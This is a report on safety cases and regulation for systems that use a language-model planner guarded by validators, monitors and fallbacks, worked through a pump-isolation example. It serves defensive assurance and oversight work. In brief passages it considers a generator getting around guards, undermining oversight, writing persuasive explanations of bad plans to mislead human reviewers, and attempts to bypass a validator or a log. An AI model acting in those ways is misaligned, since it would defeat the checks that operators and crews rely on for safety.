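Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour basing the assurance argument on the whole system. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, which they can do for a short program but not for a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend treating the model as untrusted and surrounding it with several layers of *guards*, simpler components that check what it does. In the pump system, the validator and the monitor are guards.

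*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes this as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby expect huge numbers of individually rare defects to remain in a model even after further training and better prompts. The DESPITE robot tests give some support to this view, since even the strongest planners produced many dangerous plans.

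One strong reply is that there are some hazards that no simple guard can recognise. A guard needs a description of what to stop, and nobody has formally defined a kitchen that is safe for a toddler. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for general-purpose assistants, and that the checking will often need more AI. An operator then has to include the AI checker's error rate in the safety case, or rely partly on the generator's tendency to avoid danger.

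Guards may also depend on machine learning to perceive the world. The pump's monitor reads valve switches and a level sensor, but a self-driving car's guard relies on a vision system. A perfect rule about stopping for pedestrians doesn't help if the vision system fails to detect them. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that, from their perspective, nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built with machine learning. A second vision system of a different design may help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that the two would fail independently.

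Even a case about the system must show that the generator can't get around the guards. Habli and colleagues list undermining oversight among the capabilities that are worrying in any setting. When the guard is a validator, engineers can support this claim by checking access rights, without establishing what the model is inclined to do. The claim is harder to support when the guard is a person, because a generator can write a persuasive explanation of a bad plan.

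The argument about the system is much stronger for isolating pumps than for a household robot, because people can write down most of the rules for pump isolation and simple sensors supply most of the facts.

### A case for the pump

A compact case for the pump company could look like this, with G for goals, S for the strategy and E for evidence:

The goal (G1) is to show that at most 1 executed isolation plan in 10,000 harms the crew, for this plant and these versions of the rules and validator. The argument (S1) considers both plans that break a rule and plans that obey them all.

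    G2  No plan that breaks a rule is executed.
        G3  The validator accepts no plan that breaks a rule.
            E1  machine-checked proof
            E2  tests of the parts the proof leaves out
        G4  Only plans the validator accepted reach crews or valves.
            E3  review of access rights
            E4  attempts to bypass the validator, all blocked

    G5  At most 1 rule-abiding plan in 1,000 is dangerous.
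        E5  3,000 random jobs compared with the plant, no gaps found

    G6  When a rule-abiding plan is dangerous, the monitor and
        fallback protect the crew at least 9 times in 10.
        E6  29 trials with hidden hazards, all handled safely
```

If G2 is true, plans that break a rule do no harm. Rule-abiding plans harm the crew at most 1/1,000 × 1/10 of the time, or one in 10,000. Multiplying these doesn't assume independence, because G6 is about the cases where the plan is dangerous.

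The 3,000 inspections and the 29 trials each give 95% confidence, as long as they are independent and representative. If the engineers also have a 1% doubt about G2, the doubts add up to at most 11%, which leaves at least 89% confidence in G1. At 5,000 isolations a year, G1 would still allow the system to harm a crew once every two years on average, so the operators of a real site would want a stricter target and more evidence.

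The step from G2, G5 and G6 to G1 is *deductive*, meaning that G1 must be true if the other three are. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend making every step in an argument deductive and acknowledge that this can require additional evidence. A looser case might infer "the system is safe" from "3,000 test plans passed the validator", without mentioning that the rules might be incomplete. The deductive version needs G5 to address that possibility, which requires 3,000 inspections.

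G6 is probably the weakest claim because it covers hazards that the rule writers missed, and the engineers can only run trials with hazards they have thought of. If all 29 trials used leaks and the real hazard is trapped pressure, a level sensor may not react.

None of the safety claims depends on the generator's success rate. A new generator wouldn't affect G5 either, as long as the inspectors looked for any dangerous plan the rules would allow, not just faults in the old generator's plans. If a language model also translates the requests, the company has to repeat part of the inspection whenever that model changes.

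### What each part has to show

The compact case leaves out the judge, the confidence score and the human reviewer. A site that relies on any of them needs a claim for each:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Likeliest defeater | Redo after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | almost every dangerous plan breaks a rule | comparison with the actual pipework; known-bad plans | equipment missing from the model, such as a bypass | inspect the altered pipework; rerun the known-bad plans |
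| Validator | it accepts no plan that breaks a rule | proof; comparison with a second validator; seeded faults | a bug in a part the proof leaves out | the affected proof and tests if its code changes |
| Judge | it accepts few of this generator's bad plans | a labelled sample of the generator's own mistakes | it overlooks the same faults as the generator | test on a new sample if the judge, prompt or generator changes |
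| Confidence score | plans scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time | past scores and outcomes at this site | the work no longer resembles those records | recalibrate if the generator, its settings or the validator's rules change |
| Monitor | it detects danger early enough for the fallback to work | trials with leaks of known size | the sensor measures the wrong thing | repeat the trials; recalculate the alarm setting if the fallback gets slower |
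| Fallback | it keeps the crew safe from every step of the plan | trials that start it after each step | it needs equipment that has also failed | repeat the trials for each step affected |
| Human reviewer | they miss fewer than 5% of known kinds of bad plan | known-bad plans hidden in the normal queue | fatigue, or a fault nobody tested | repeat if the workload, staff or display changes |
| Generator | it proposes an acceptable plan for most requests | results on the site's past requests | the provider updates the model | rerun those requests, then retest the judge and score |

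The assurance case claims that the generator is useful, not that it is safe. But a company that relies on the judge or the confidence score for safety has to redo part of its case whenever it adopts a new version of the generator.

### Evidence for the validator

The case depends heavily on G3, so the validator needs more than one kind of evidence. A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind, because it covers every possible plan. The proof by Abdulaziz and Lammich does not cover the parser, so engineers have to test that separately. Proof checkers can have bugs too, as the bogus Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, so the case should record which version of the checker was used. Engineers can then recheck the proof if somebody finds a bug in that version.

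Aviation and car standards require engineers to *qualify* certain software tools if nobody otherwise checks the tools' output. To qualify a tool, engineers state what they rely on it for, test it for that use and list its known faults. Qualification suits a program that engineers use while building a system. The validator also makes safety decisions while the system runs, so the company should hold it to the standards for operational safety software.

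A second team can write another validator from the same definition of a valid plan, and the company can run both on millions of random plans. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. This test would quickly reveal if the validators apply additions and deletions in different orders when a step adds and deletes the same fact. It could also have caught VAL's error with object names, if the random names included pairs like OA and OB. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have made the same mistake.

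*Seeded faults* measure how good the tests are. Engineers make 50 copies of the validator and put one bug in each, such as skipping the last precondition. If their tests expose 45 of the 50, the tests catch about 90% of such bugs. If the same tests have found nine real bugs, there were probably about ten, so about one remains. This estimate tends to be optimistic because it assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as the ones engineers thought of planting.

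### Relying on published results

The company might want to save time by using published error rates in its case. In their 2026 review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine main claims using GRADE, a system developed for medical evidence. Each claim started at "high" and lost a level for each of four problems it had: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. "Very low" means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one.

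Seven of the nine claims got the lowest grade:

| Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|
| no tested agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | moderate |
| models write syntactically correct temporal logic over 90% of the time | moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL translations are semantically correct | very low |
| enforcing temporal rules gives 100% conformance in closed settings | very low |
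| static checks find structural faults in workflows in under a second | very low |
| a probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | very low |
| enforcement lowers the safe success rate | very low |
| self-critique improves plans by about 20% | very low |
| a method using the verifier Dafny completes 86% of proofs | very low |

The grades may be too high, because GRADE normally starts non-randomised evidence at "low" and Dantas and colleagues started at "high". They did so because benchmark tests are more controlled than most non-randomised studies. From the usual starting point, the two moderate claims would drop to low. One reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found that the review had missed 11 relevant studies and included three that didn't belong.

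A method with a grade of very low may still work. ProbGuard may work well at the plant, but its warning times there could be quite different from those in a driving simulator. Published results can help the company choose a monitor and decide which failures to test for, but the company needs its own measurements to support a claim about its site.

Much of the pump case still holds despite this problem, because the validator's proof applies at any site that runs the same program, and the inspections and trials come from the plant itself. A case that relied on a judge's published false-acceptance rate would lose most of its support.

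### AMLAS, SACE and cases for language models

The University of York has developed two of the best-known methods for building safety cases for systems that use machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe one for a single machine-learning component. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system's safety.
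2. Set its safety requirements.
3. Justify the data used to train and test it.
4. Train it.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Deploy it in the larger system.

Each stage has a template argument and a list of evidence to produce, with 34 items across all the stages. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a complete published example for a component that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake.

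Habli and colleagues report how AMLAS helped with a model that recommended drug doses for sepsis. The original model recommended a sudden large change in dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. They added a training penalty for such changes and changed the model's inputs, and the rate fell to 8%.

AMLAS does not fit a purchased language model well. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is built around offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before using it. The pump company did not choose the generator's training data and probably can't inspect it, so it could not complete AMLAS's third stage. The company could still use AMLAS for a small model it trains itself, such as one that spots leaks in camera images.

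York's other method, SACE, covers the whole system. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, set safety requirements, and show that the design meets them and copes with failures. They must also show that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions, for example when a supervisor asks for a pump that is missing from the domain model. Engineers using SACE can treat a language model as one more component that may fail. Habli and colleagues add that a monitor can reduce how much engineers have to prove about the AI component.

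Habli and colleagues propose a separate argument about general-purpose models, such as language models, that covers their dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. They say work on such arguments is at an early stage. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) warns that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which assume a specific context. Assurance 2.0 applies to any technology, including language models, but it doesn't provide the evidence that a model is safe.

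No one seems to have published a complete safety case for a system with a language-model planner. The closest is *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which offers reusable argument templates for driving systems that combine vision, language and action, but these still need claims and evidence for a particular vehicle. Anthropic has published preliminary safety cases, but they support its policy on the risks of increasingly capable models, not the use of a planner in a particular workplace. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models "nascent". The pump company would therefore have to write much of its case without an example to follow.

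### Evidence from operation and withdrawing approval

A safety case needs updating as evidence comes in from real use. The company should log every request, plan, verdict, sensor reading and action, along with the versions of the software and rules. Without the versions, an engineer investigating a bad plan may not be able to reproduce the decision to approve it.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a log that is hard to falsify. Each record contains a code calculated from the previous record, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Only the component that carries out actions has the credentials to change anything, which makes it harder for an action to go unrecorded. The records also store the tool responses that influenced each step, so that an investigator can replay the run. In tests, the prototype detected the altered records and bypass attempts, and it added about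 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. The guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the recorder. The log can still contain a wrong reading even if nobody has tampered with it, such as "closed" for the worn inlet valve.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. If the monitor finds liquid in the casing after a valid plan has drained the pump, nobody is hurt, but the company learns of either a gap in its rules or a fault in its equipment.

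The company should decide in advance which events will make it withdraw approval, because after months without an accident, managers may be inclined to explain a warning away. For the pump, the triggers could be:

| Event | Claim in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| the validator accepts one plan that breaks a rule | G3 | stop executing plans |
| one command reaches a valve without an accepted plan | G4 | stop executing plans |
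| ten accepted plans in a year turn out to be dangerous | G5 | have an engineer inspect the pipework before every job |
| the fallback starts too late once | G6 | stop opening casings under the system's plans |
| the validator's rejection rate doubles in a week | none of the safety claims | look for a change in the generator or the requests |

The third trigger is set at ten dangerous plans in a year to allow for chance. G5 permits an average of up to five a year, and at that rate ten or more would occur in only about 3% of years. Each of the first nine may still reveal a gap in the rules, which the company should fix without waiting for the tenth. A year without any near misses is reassuring only if the sensors and the reporting work, which the company can test by introducing a harmless leak and checking that it gets reported.

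Fixing the fault that caused a withdrawal isn't enough to restore approval. If a near miss reveals a bypass on a job that the inspectors had passed, adding the bypass to the rules makes that pump safer, but the discovery casts doubt on the other 2,999 inspections, because the inspectors may have missed similar pipes elsewhere. Even if they missed nothing else, 3,000 jobs with one gap are too few to support G5 with 95% confidence. The company would need about 4,700 inspected jobs with no second gap.

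## What regulators ask for, sector by sector

The pump company can choose its own target for harmful plans, but in a regulated industry an authority also has to accept the evidence. Some of the relevant texts are binding laws, while others are guidance on how to comply or voluntary technical standards. Aviation has gone furthest in describing how to use a component that nobody can fully verify, although most of its texts on AI are still proposals.

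### Aviation: checking what a tool produces

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes close to giving explicit credit for a separate checker. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if the organisation fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

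Suppose an aircraft maintenance firm has a language model write the order of work for replacing a fuel pump, and a validator checks every plan. The firm could argue that the validator makes evidence about the model unnecessary, but it would still need to show that the validator's rules are complete and that someone other than their author had reviewed them. A validator whose rules omit a bypass pipe can't fully verify the plan, and the check is hardly independent if the same model translated the manual into those rules.

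EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 0, the system processes information without a link to a decision. At Level 1, it helps a person decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A planner would be at Level 1 if a supervisor had to approve every plan, and at Level 2 or 3 if it commanded valves directly. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

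In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to bring aviation rules into line with the EU's AI Act. They are not yet binding. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 but leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for later.

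A separate concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), goes further by adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. EASA released it in June, and the consultation closed on 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope, but only under strict limits on how critical their function may be. The essay also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do at Level 3. A validator with a monitor might fill that role, though the essay doesn't describe what evidence EASA would want for it.

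According to the same essay, EASA doesn't count a traditional program as symbolic AI if people wrote every rule into it and can trace each one. A checker that replays a list of actions is clearly such a program. A checker built on a theorem prover or classical planner draws its own inferences from a body of facts, so it might count as AI and need its own assurance, even though it doesn't learn.

EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant at a first meeting for the system's intended function, its operating limits, the person's role, the sources of its data, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring it in service. The pump company's safety case already covers most of these. The company would have the most trouble documenting the generator's training data.

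### Aviation: a recovery function around an untrusted one

Aircraft makers normally show before certification that each piece of software is good enough, by following set processes for designing and testing it. The buyer of a language model has no records of such processes. ASTM's voluntary *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes an alternative called *run-time assurance*, which is the Simplex architecture. It allows a part to remain unassured as long as assured parts around it keep the aircraft within safe limits.

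| Part | What it does | Equivalent for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| complex function | does the work, without accepted assurance | generator |
| input manager | cleans incoming data and checks that readings are consistent | program comparing valve positions with liquid levels |
| safety monitor | detects danger and chooses who is in control | monitor |
| switch | passes on commands from exactly one source | gate in front of the valve controls |
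| recovery function | keeps the system in a safe state | fallback |

A separate checker lowers the burden of evidence on the model here but raises it for the other four parts. Designers first assess how much harm a failure of the complex function could do, and that determines how much evidence the monitor and the recovery function need. A monitor must therefore be very well proven if it checks a weak generator in a dangerous job.

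The input manager could help with the worn inlet valve. It must check measurements against a known model of how they should behave together, so it should not pass on a "closed" reading as reliable while liquid rises in the drained casing.

Designers also have to calculate where the protection works. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of operating conditions in which monitor $j$ reliably detects danger, and $D_{RF_i}$ the set in which recovery function $i$ reliably keeps the system safe, the permitted region is

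$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

Suppose a plant has 100 pumps, of which 80 have a suitable level sensor and 70 have an upstream valve that can stop a leak. If only 60 have both, the system may isolate only those 60 under this practice, because a sensor is not enough without the valve as a fallback.

Designers must also add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, the same calculation that set the casing alarm at 9 litres. They should set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent "chattering", in which control keeps switching between the two functions.

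ASTM's worked example is a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it afterwards. The unassured function is the pilot, who is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious. The practice doesn't mention language models, but its definition of a complex function would include them because it covers any component that hasn't been through accepted design assurance.

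According to ASTM, the 2021 edition also lets designers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This may be the most useful part of the practice for a company whose model provider releases a new version every few months.

The committee wrote the practice with drones in mind and suggests only that it may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. Designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. An authority still has to accept the approach for a particular aircraft.

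### Aviation: assuring the learned component

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in July 2024, treats run-time assurance as a research topic. It lists three questions that somebody has to answer first:

1. Did the designers build the evaluation model, which decides when to switch, correctly?
2. If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the primary system?
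3. How confident must the authority be in the backup's guarantee?

The first question is much harder to answer than the second, because it includes whether the rules and sensors cover the real hazards. The second is easy to answer for the pump, since the fallback is safe but doesn't repair anything. Conservative Bayesian methods are meant to answer the third, and the roadmap sets no figure.

The FAA expects most existing rules to work for AI, with the big exception of traceability. Engineers normally trace each line of software back to a requirement, and each requirement to a higher one, but nobody can trace a trained network's weights to the aircraft's requirements. Under one alternative that the FAA is exploring with NASA, engineers would instead argue that the system has three "Overarching Properties": intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, these mean that the engineers have specified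 the right behaviour, the system does what they specified, and anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. Paul, Prince and colleagues have since written a technical report for the FAA on assuring machine-learning systems this way.

When a generator's plans must pass a validator, the first two properties correspond to writing the right rules and checking the plans against them. Innocuity would then depend on whether the generator can affect anything without going through the validator.

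The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can assure the safety of a learned system before use, but they have to do so again for each new version. That conflicts with ASTM's lighter treatment of upgrades, at least until the FAA decides how much credit to give a monitor. Learning systems are a lower priority, and the FAA expected them to remain in exploratory research for more than three years.

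The FAA's roadmap discusses language models only as tools for paperwork, such as testing software, tracing requirements or looking for gaps in compliance reports. The FAA notes that the models' output can be false and that companies remain responsible for their documents however they produce them. It also objects to describing AI as a copilot, because that blurs who is responsible. The designer is responsible for the system unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

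The FAA wants companies to start with low-risk functions. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It gave no date for formal advisory circulars, and its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

Meanwhile, industry is writing a standard for the learned component itself. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe a draft limited to models that developers train offline with supervised learning and then freeze. The draft excludes functions above assurance level C, whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also doesn't cover information security or human factors.

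A general-purpose language model doesn't fit the standard, because most of its training isn't supervised in this sense. AMLAS has much the same limitation. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December, with supporting documents and an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in 2027. An operator of a language-model planner therefore can't wait for this standard and would do better to build its argument around the monitor.

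### Medicine

In the United States, a clinician's review can exempt software from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it makes its recommendations to a health professional, lets that professional review the basis for each one instead of relying mainly on the software, and does not analyse medical images or signals.

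Software that uses a language model to propose a drug plan may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it shows the guideline and patient data behind the plan and a doctor has time to check them. If the same model sets an infusion pump directly, it is a device, and the manufacturer normally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Under FDA guidance, the exemption is also harder to claim for urgent decisions, because the doctor may not have time for an independent review.

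The exemption requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a plan, but it doesn't require evidence of how often doctors catch bad plans. A hospital that uses exempt software for dangerous treatments should therefore measure how often its reviewers miss them.

In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled medical device software to submit a description of the device and its users, a risk assessment, details of the data and model, validation results and plans for monitoring. The guidance covers AI-enabled device software in general, including software that uses a language model. A validator inside the device would be part of its design, and the manufacturer could present it as a risk control.

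In 2022, Congress wrote into law a separate procedure for updates. A manufacturer can file a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

A manufacturer that retrains its own dosing model could commit to releasing a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. This is harder with a purchased language model, because the buyer may not learn what the provider changed. The buyer could keep using one version and describe a switch to another as a planned change, but it would have to convince the FDA that its tests would reveal any new faults.

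British regulators may take a different approach. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) contains the September 2026 recommendations of an independent commission that advises the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, but has no legal powers. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that current regulatory approaches suit products that stay the same and are easier to assess at one point in time.

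*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* describes a proposal for staged authorisation, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once evidence showed that it was safe and worked in practice. Monitoring would continue throughout the product's life.

A stage of use supervised by clinicians would produce the real-world evidence that most published studies lack. But it has to be long enough to rule out a worrying failure rate, and the clinicians have to notice the harmful recommendations.

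### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States published joint considerations for developing AI systems. The considerations are principles, not requirements, and cover AI generally, with no separate regime for language models. The regulators want developers to match their safeguards to the consequences of a failure and to how much autonomy the AI has. They also acknowledge that an AI component's probability of failure is currently hard to quantify.

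That favours designs in which the AI's failures matter little. At Sizewell B, the assessors could consider a failure rate for the complex shutdown system because engineers had built it under strict controls. They would have to give a language model no credit for safety and ask whether the rest of the plant stays safe when every plan the model produces is bad.

British practice for software in reactor safety systems supports the same conclusion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for evidence of "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed high standards throughout, and for independent checking of the finished product. The buyer of a language model can offer almost no evidence of production excellence. A short validator with a machine-checked proof could do well on both, although its rules would still need the same scrutiny.

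### Road vehicles and machinery

Carmakers have two standards for this kind of problem, both voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires them. One of them, UL 4600, covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars and requires a safety case. It lists hazards and arguments that the case must address, and it calls for measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold. It doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving or prescribe a technology, so a developer can argue that a simple checker keeps a language-model planner safe, as long as the case deals with faults in the checker's sensors and rules.

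ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's existing safety standards to systems that contain AI, with requirements for the data, the development process and the assurance argument. Most of these requirements concern the AI component, so a carmaker that buys a language model would have trouble showing that it meets them.

For machinery and other industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a more direct way to claim credit for separation. It classifies AI by its role:

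| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | part of a safety function while the system runs |
| B | used only while engineers develop the safety function |
| C | outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | outside the safety function and kept from affecting it |

The pump's generator would probably belong at level C. It isn't part of the validator or the monitor, but it places more demands on both when it writes more bad plans. Level D would require stronger separation. If a language model also wrote the validator's rules, that use would belong at level B. Engineers could easily overlook it because the model is no longer running when the plant starts up.

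The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can assure class I technology with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A large language model is hard to place in class I or II today, which is a good reason to keep it out of the safety function. TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn the approach into requirements that a company can claim to meet.

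### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. If the pump supplies drinking water, a planning system that helps keep it running safely could be high-risk. The Act also lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A system built on a language model is not exempt, and the model's provider has separate duties.

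The provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and test it against metrics and *probabilistic thresholds* chosen in advance;
- state its accuracy in the instructions, and make it robust, for example with backup or fail-safe plans;
- have it record events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months;
- design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it.

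Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

A validator and a fallback would help with several of the duties, but adding them doesn't remove any. The duties apply to the whole system, so the provider can meet them without explaining how the language model works inside. The requirement to choose thresholds in advance suits the pump company's approach, since its case starts from a limit of one harmful plan in 10,000. The Act doesn't specify how low a threshold has to be or how much confidence the tests must give.

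For many listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. Buyers of language models will have the same difficulty describing the vendor's changes in advance.

### Supervising agents in finance

FINRA, the private body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, has no separate approval process for AI. Its existing rules on supervision and records apply whatever software a firm uses. Rhodes and Kang point out that FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, was the first to discuss agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The report sets no new rules, but it suggests that firms consider supervision, record-keeping, testing and continued monitoring, and decide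 where a person should be involved and what limits to put on an agent's actions.

The focus shifts from what an AI system writes to what it does. Suppose an agent is allowed to look up share prices but not to place orders, and it tries to place one. Rhodes and Kang argue that the firm must be able to show that the agent lacked permission, that a gate refused the order and that no trade followed, none of which would be shown by a copy of the agent's final answer.

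A gate that records its decisions therefore helps with both supervision and recordkeeping. Rhodes and Kang add that such a record doesn't replace supervision, and an agent can stay within its permissions and still recommend a bad investment. FINRA sets no acceptable error rate, so each firm has to decide how many bad but permitted actions it will tolerate.

### Where the texts agree and differ

| Text | Status | Language models | Credit for a separate checker | After a model update |
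|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | proposals | later, or within strict limits | a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output | manage changes and monitor |
| ASTM | voluntary standard | not named, but the definition fits | yes; the evidence shifts to the monitor and fallback | few changes to the approval |
| FAA | roadmap | only for paperwork | open research question | assure each version |
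| SAE International and EUROCAE | draft standard | do not fit | covers the learned component itself | frozen models only |
| FDA | law, guidance and drafts | covered if part of a device | clinician's review can exempt the software | planned changes need no new submission |
| UK Commission | advice | AI in healthcare generally | close supervision at first | continuous monitoring |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | principles | AI generally | safeguards should match the consequences | manage throughout the system's life |
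| UL 4600 | voluntary standard | any technology | the developer can argue for it | update the safety case |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | information | AI generally | a less critical usage level | reconsider the classification |
| EU AI Act | law | covered | helps meet duties but removes none | reassess unless planned |
| FINRA | existing rules and guidance | covered | limits and human review suggested | continued monitoring |

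Nearly all of these texts call for more evidence when the possible harm is greater, and for monitoring after the system enters service. They also leave responsibility with an organisation, so an operator cannot defend a harmful plan by pointing out that the language model wrote it.

ASTM's practice and the FAA's roadmap differ most on updates. ASTM's practice requires little new evidence for a new generator if the monitor and the fallback haven't changed, while the FAA's roadmap requires every new version of a learned system to go through assurance again. ASTM's position is easier to defend when the generator can act only through a sound validator and a tested monitor. The FAA's is safer when the checker is a language-model judge or a person, because either would need retesting on the new generator's mistakes.

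None of these texts sets a maximum false-acceptance rate for a checker. The AI Act requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them, and the FAA lists how much confidence a backup requires as an open question. An operator that uses conformal prediction would also have to persuade the assessor, without a text to cite, that an average over past requests is good enough for the next one.

The completeness of the rules gets even less attention. EASA's word "fully" implies completeness, and ASTM requires designers to calculate where their protection works. But an authority that approves a validator still has to judge whether 300 or 3,000 inspections are enough to rule out missing equipment.

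### Who may assess

The texts give that judgement to different people. The FDA and the aviation and nuclear authorities examine evidence themselves. Many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems. UL 4600 calls for an assessor who is independent of the developers but may work for the same company.

Independence matters because a company that has spent years on a system has reasons to accept a weak argument. The pump company could hire an outside assessor, but there aren't many to choose from. The British technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, in a market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small share of that market. The obstacles they face include a shortage of people with the right skills and developers' reluctance to share the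 information assessors need.

The government plans to start modestly, by bringing together a group of organisations to work out a code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs. This could later lead to professional certification. Until then, buyers have no simple way to tell whether an assessor is competent.

In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims made by companies that develop the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests these models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

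Separating the generator from the checker makes the shortage less of a problem, because an assessor of the pump system doesn't need access to the language model's weights or training data. The company would still need one person who can read a machine-checked proof and another who knows how crews isolate pumps. They would have to examine the rules together, because the proof reader wouldn't notice a missing bypass and the pump expert couldn't read the notation.
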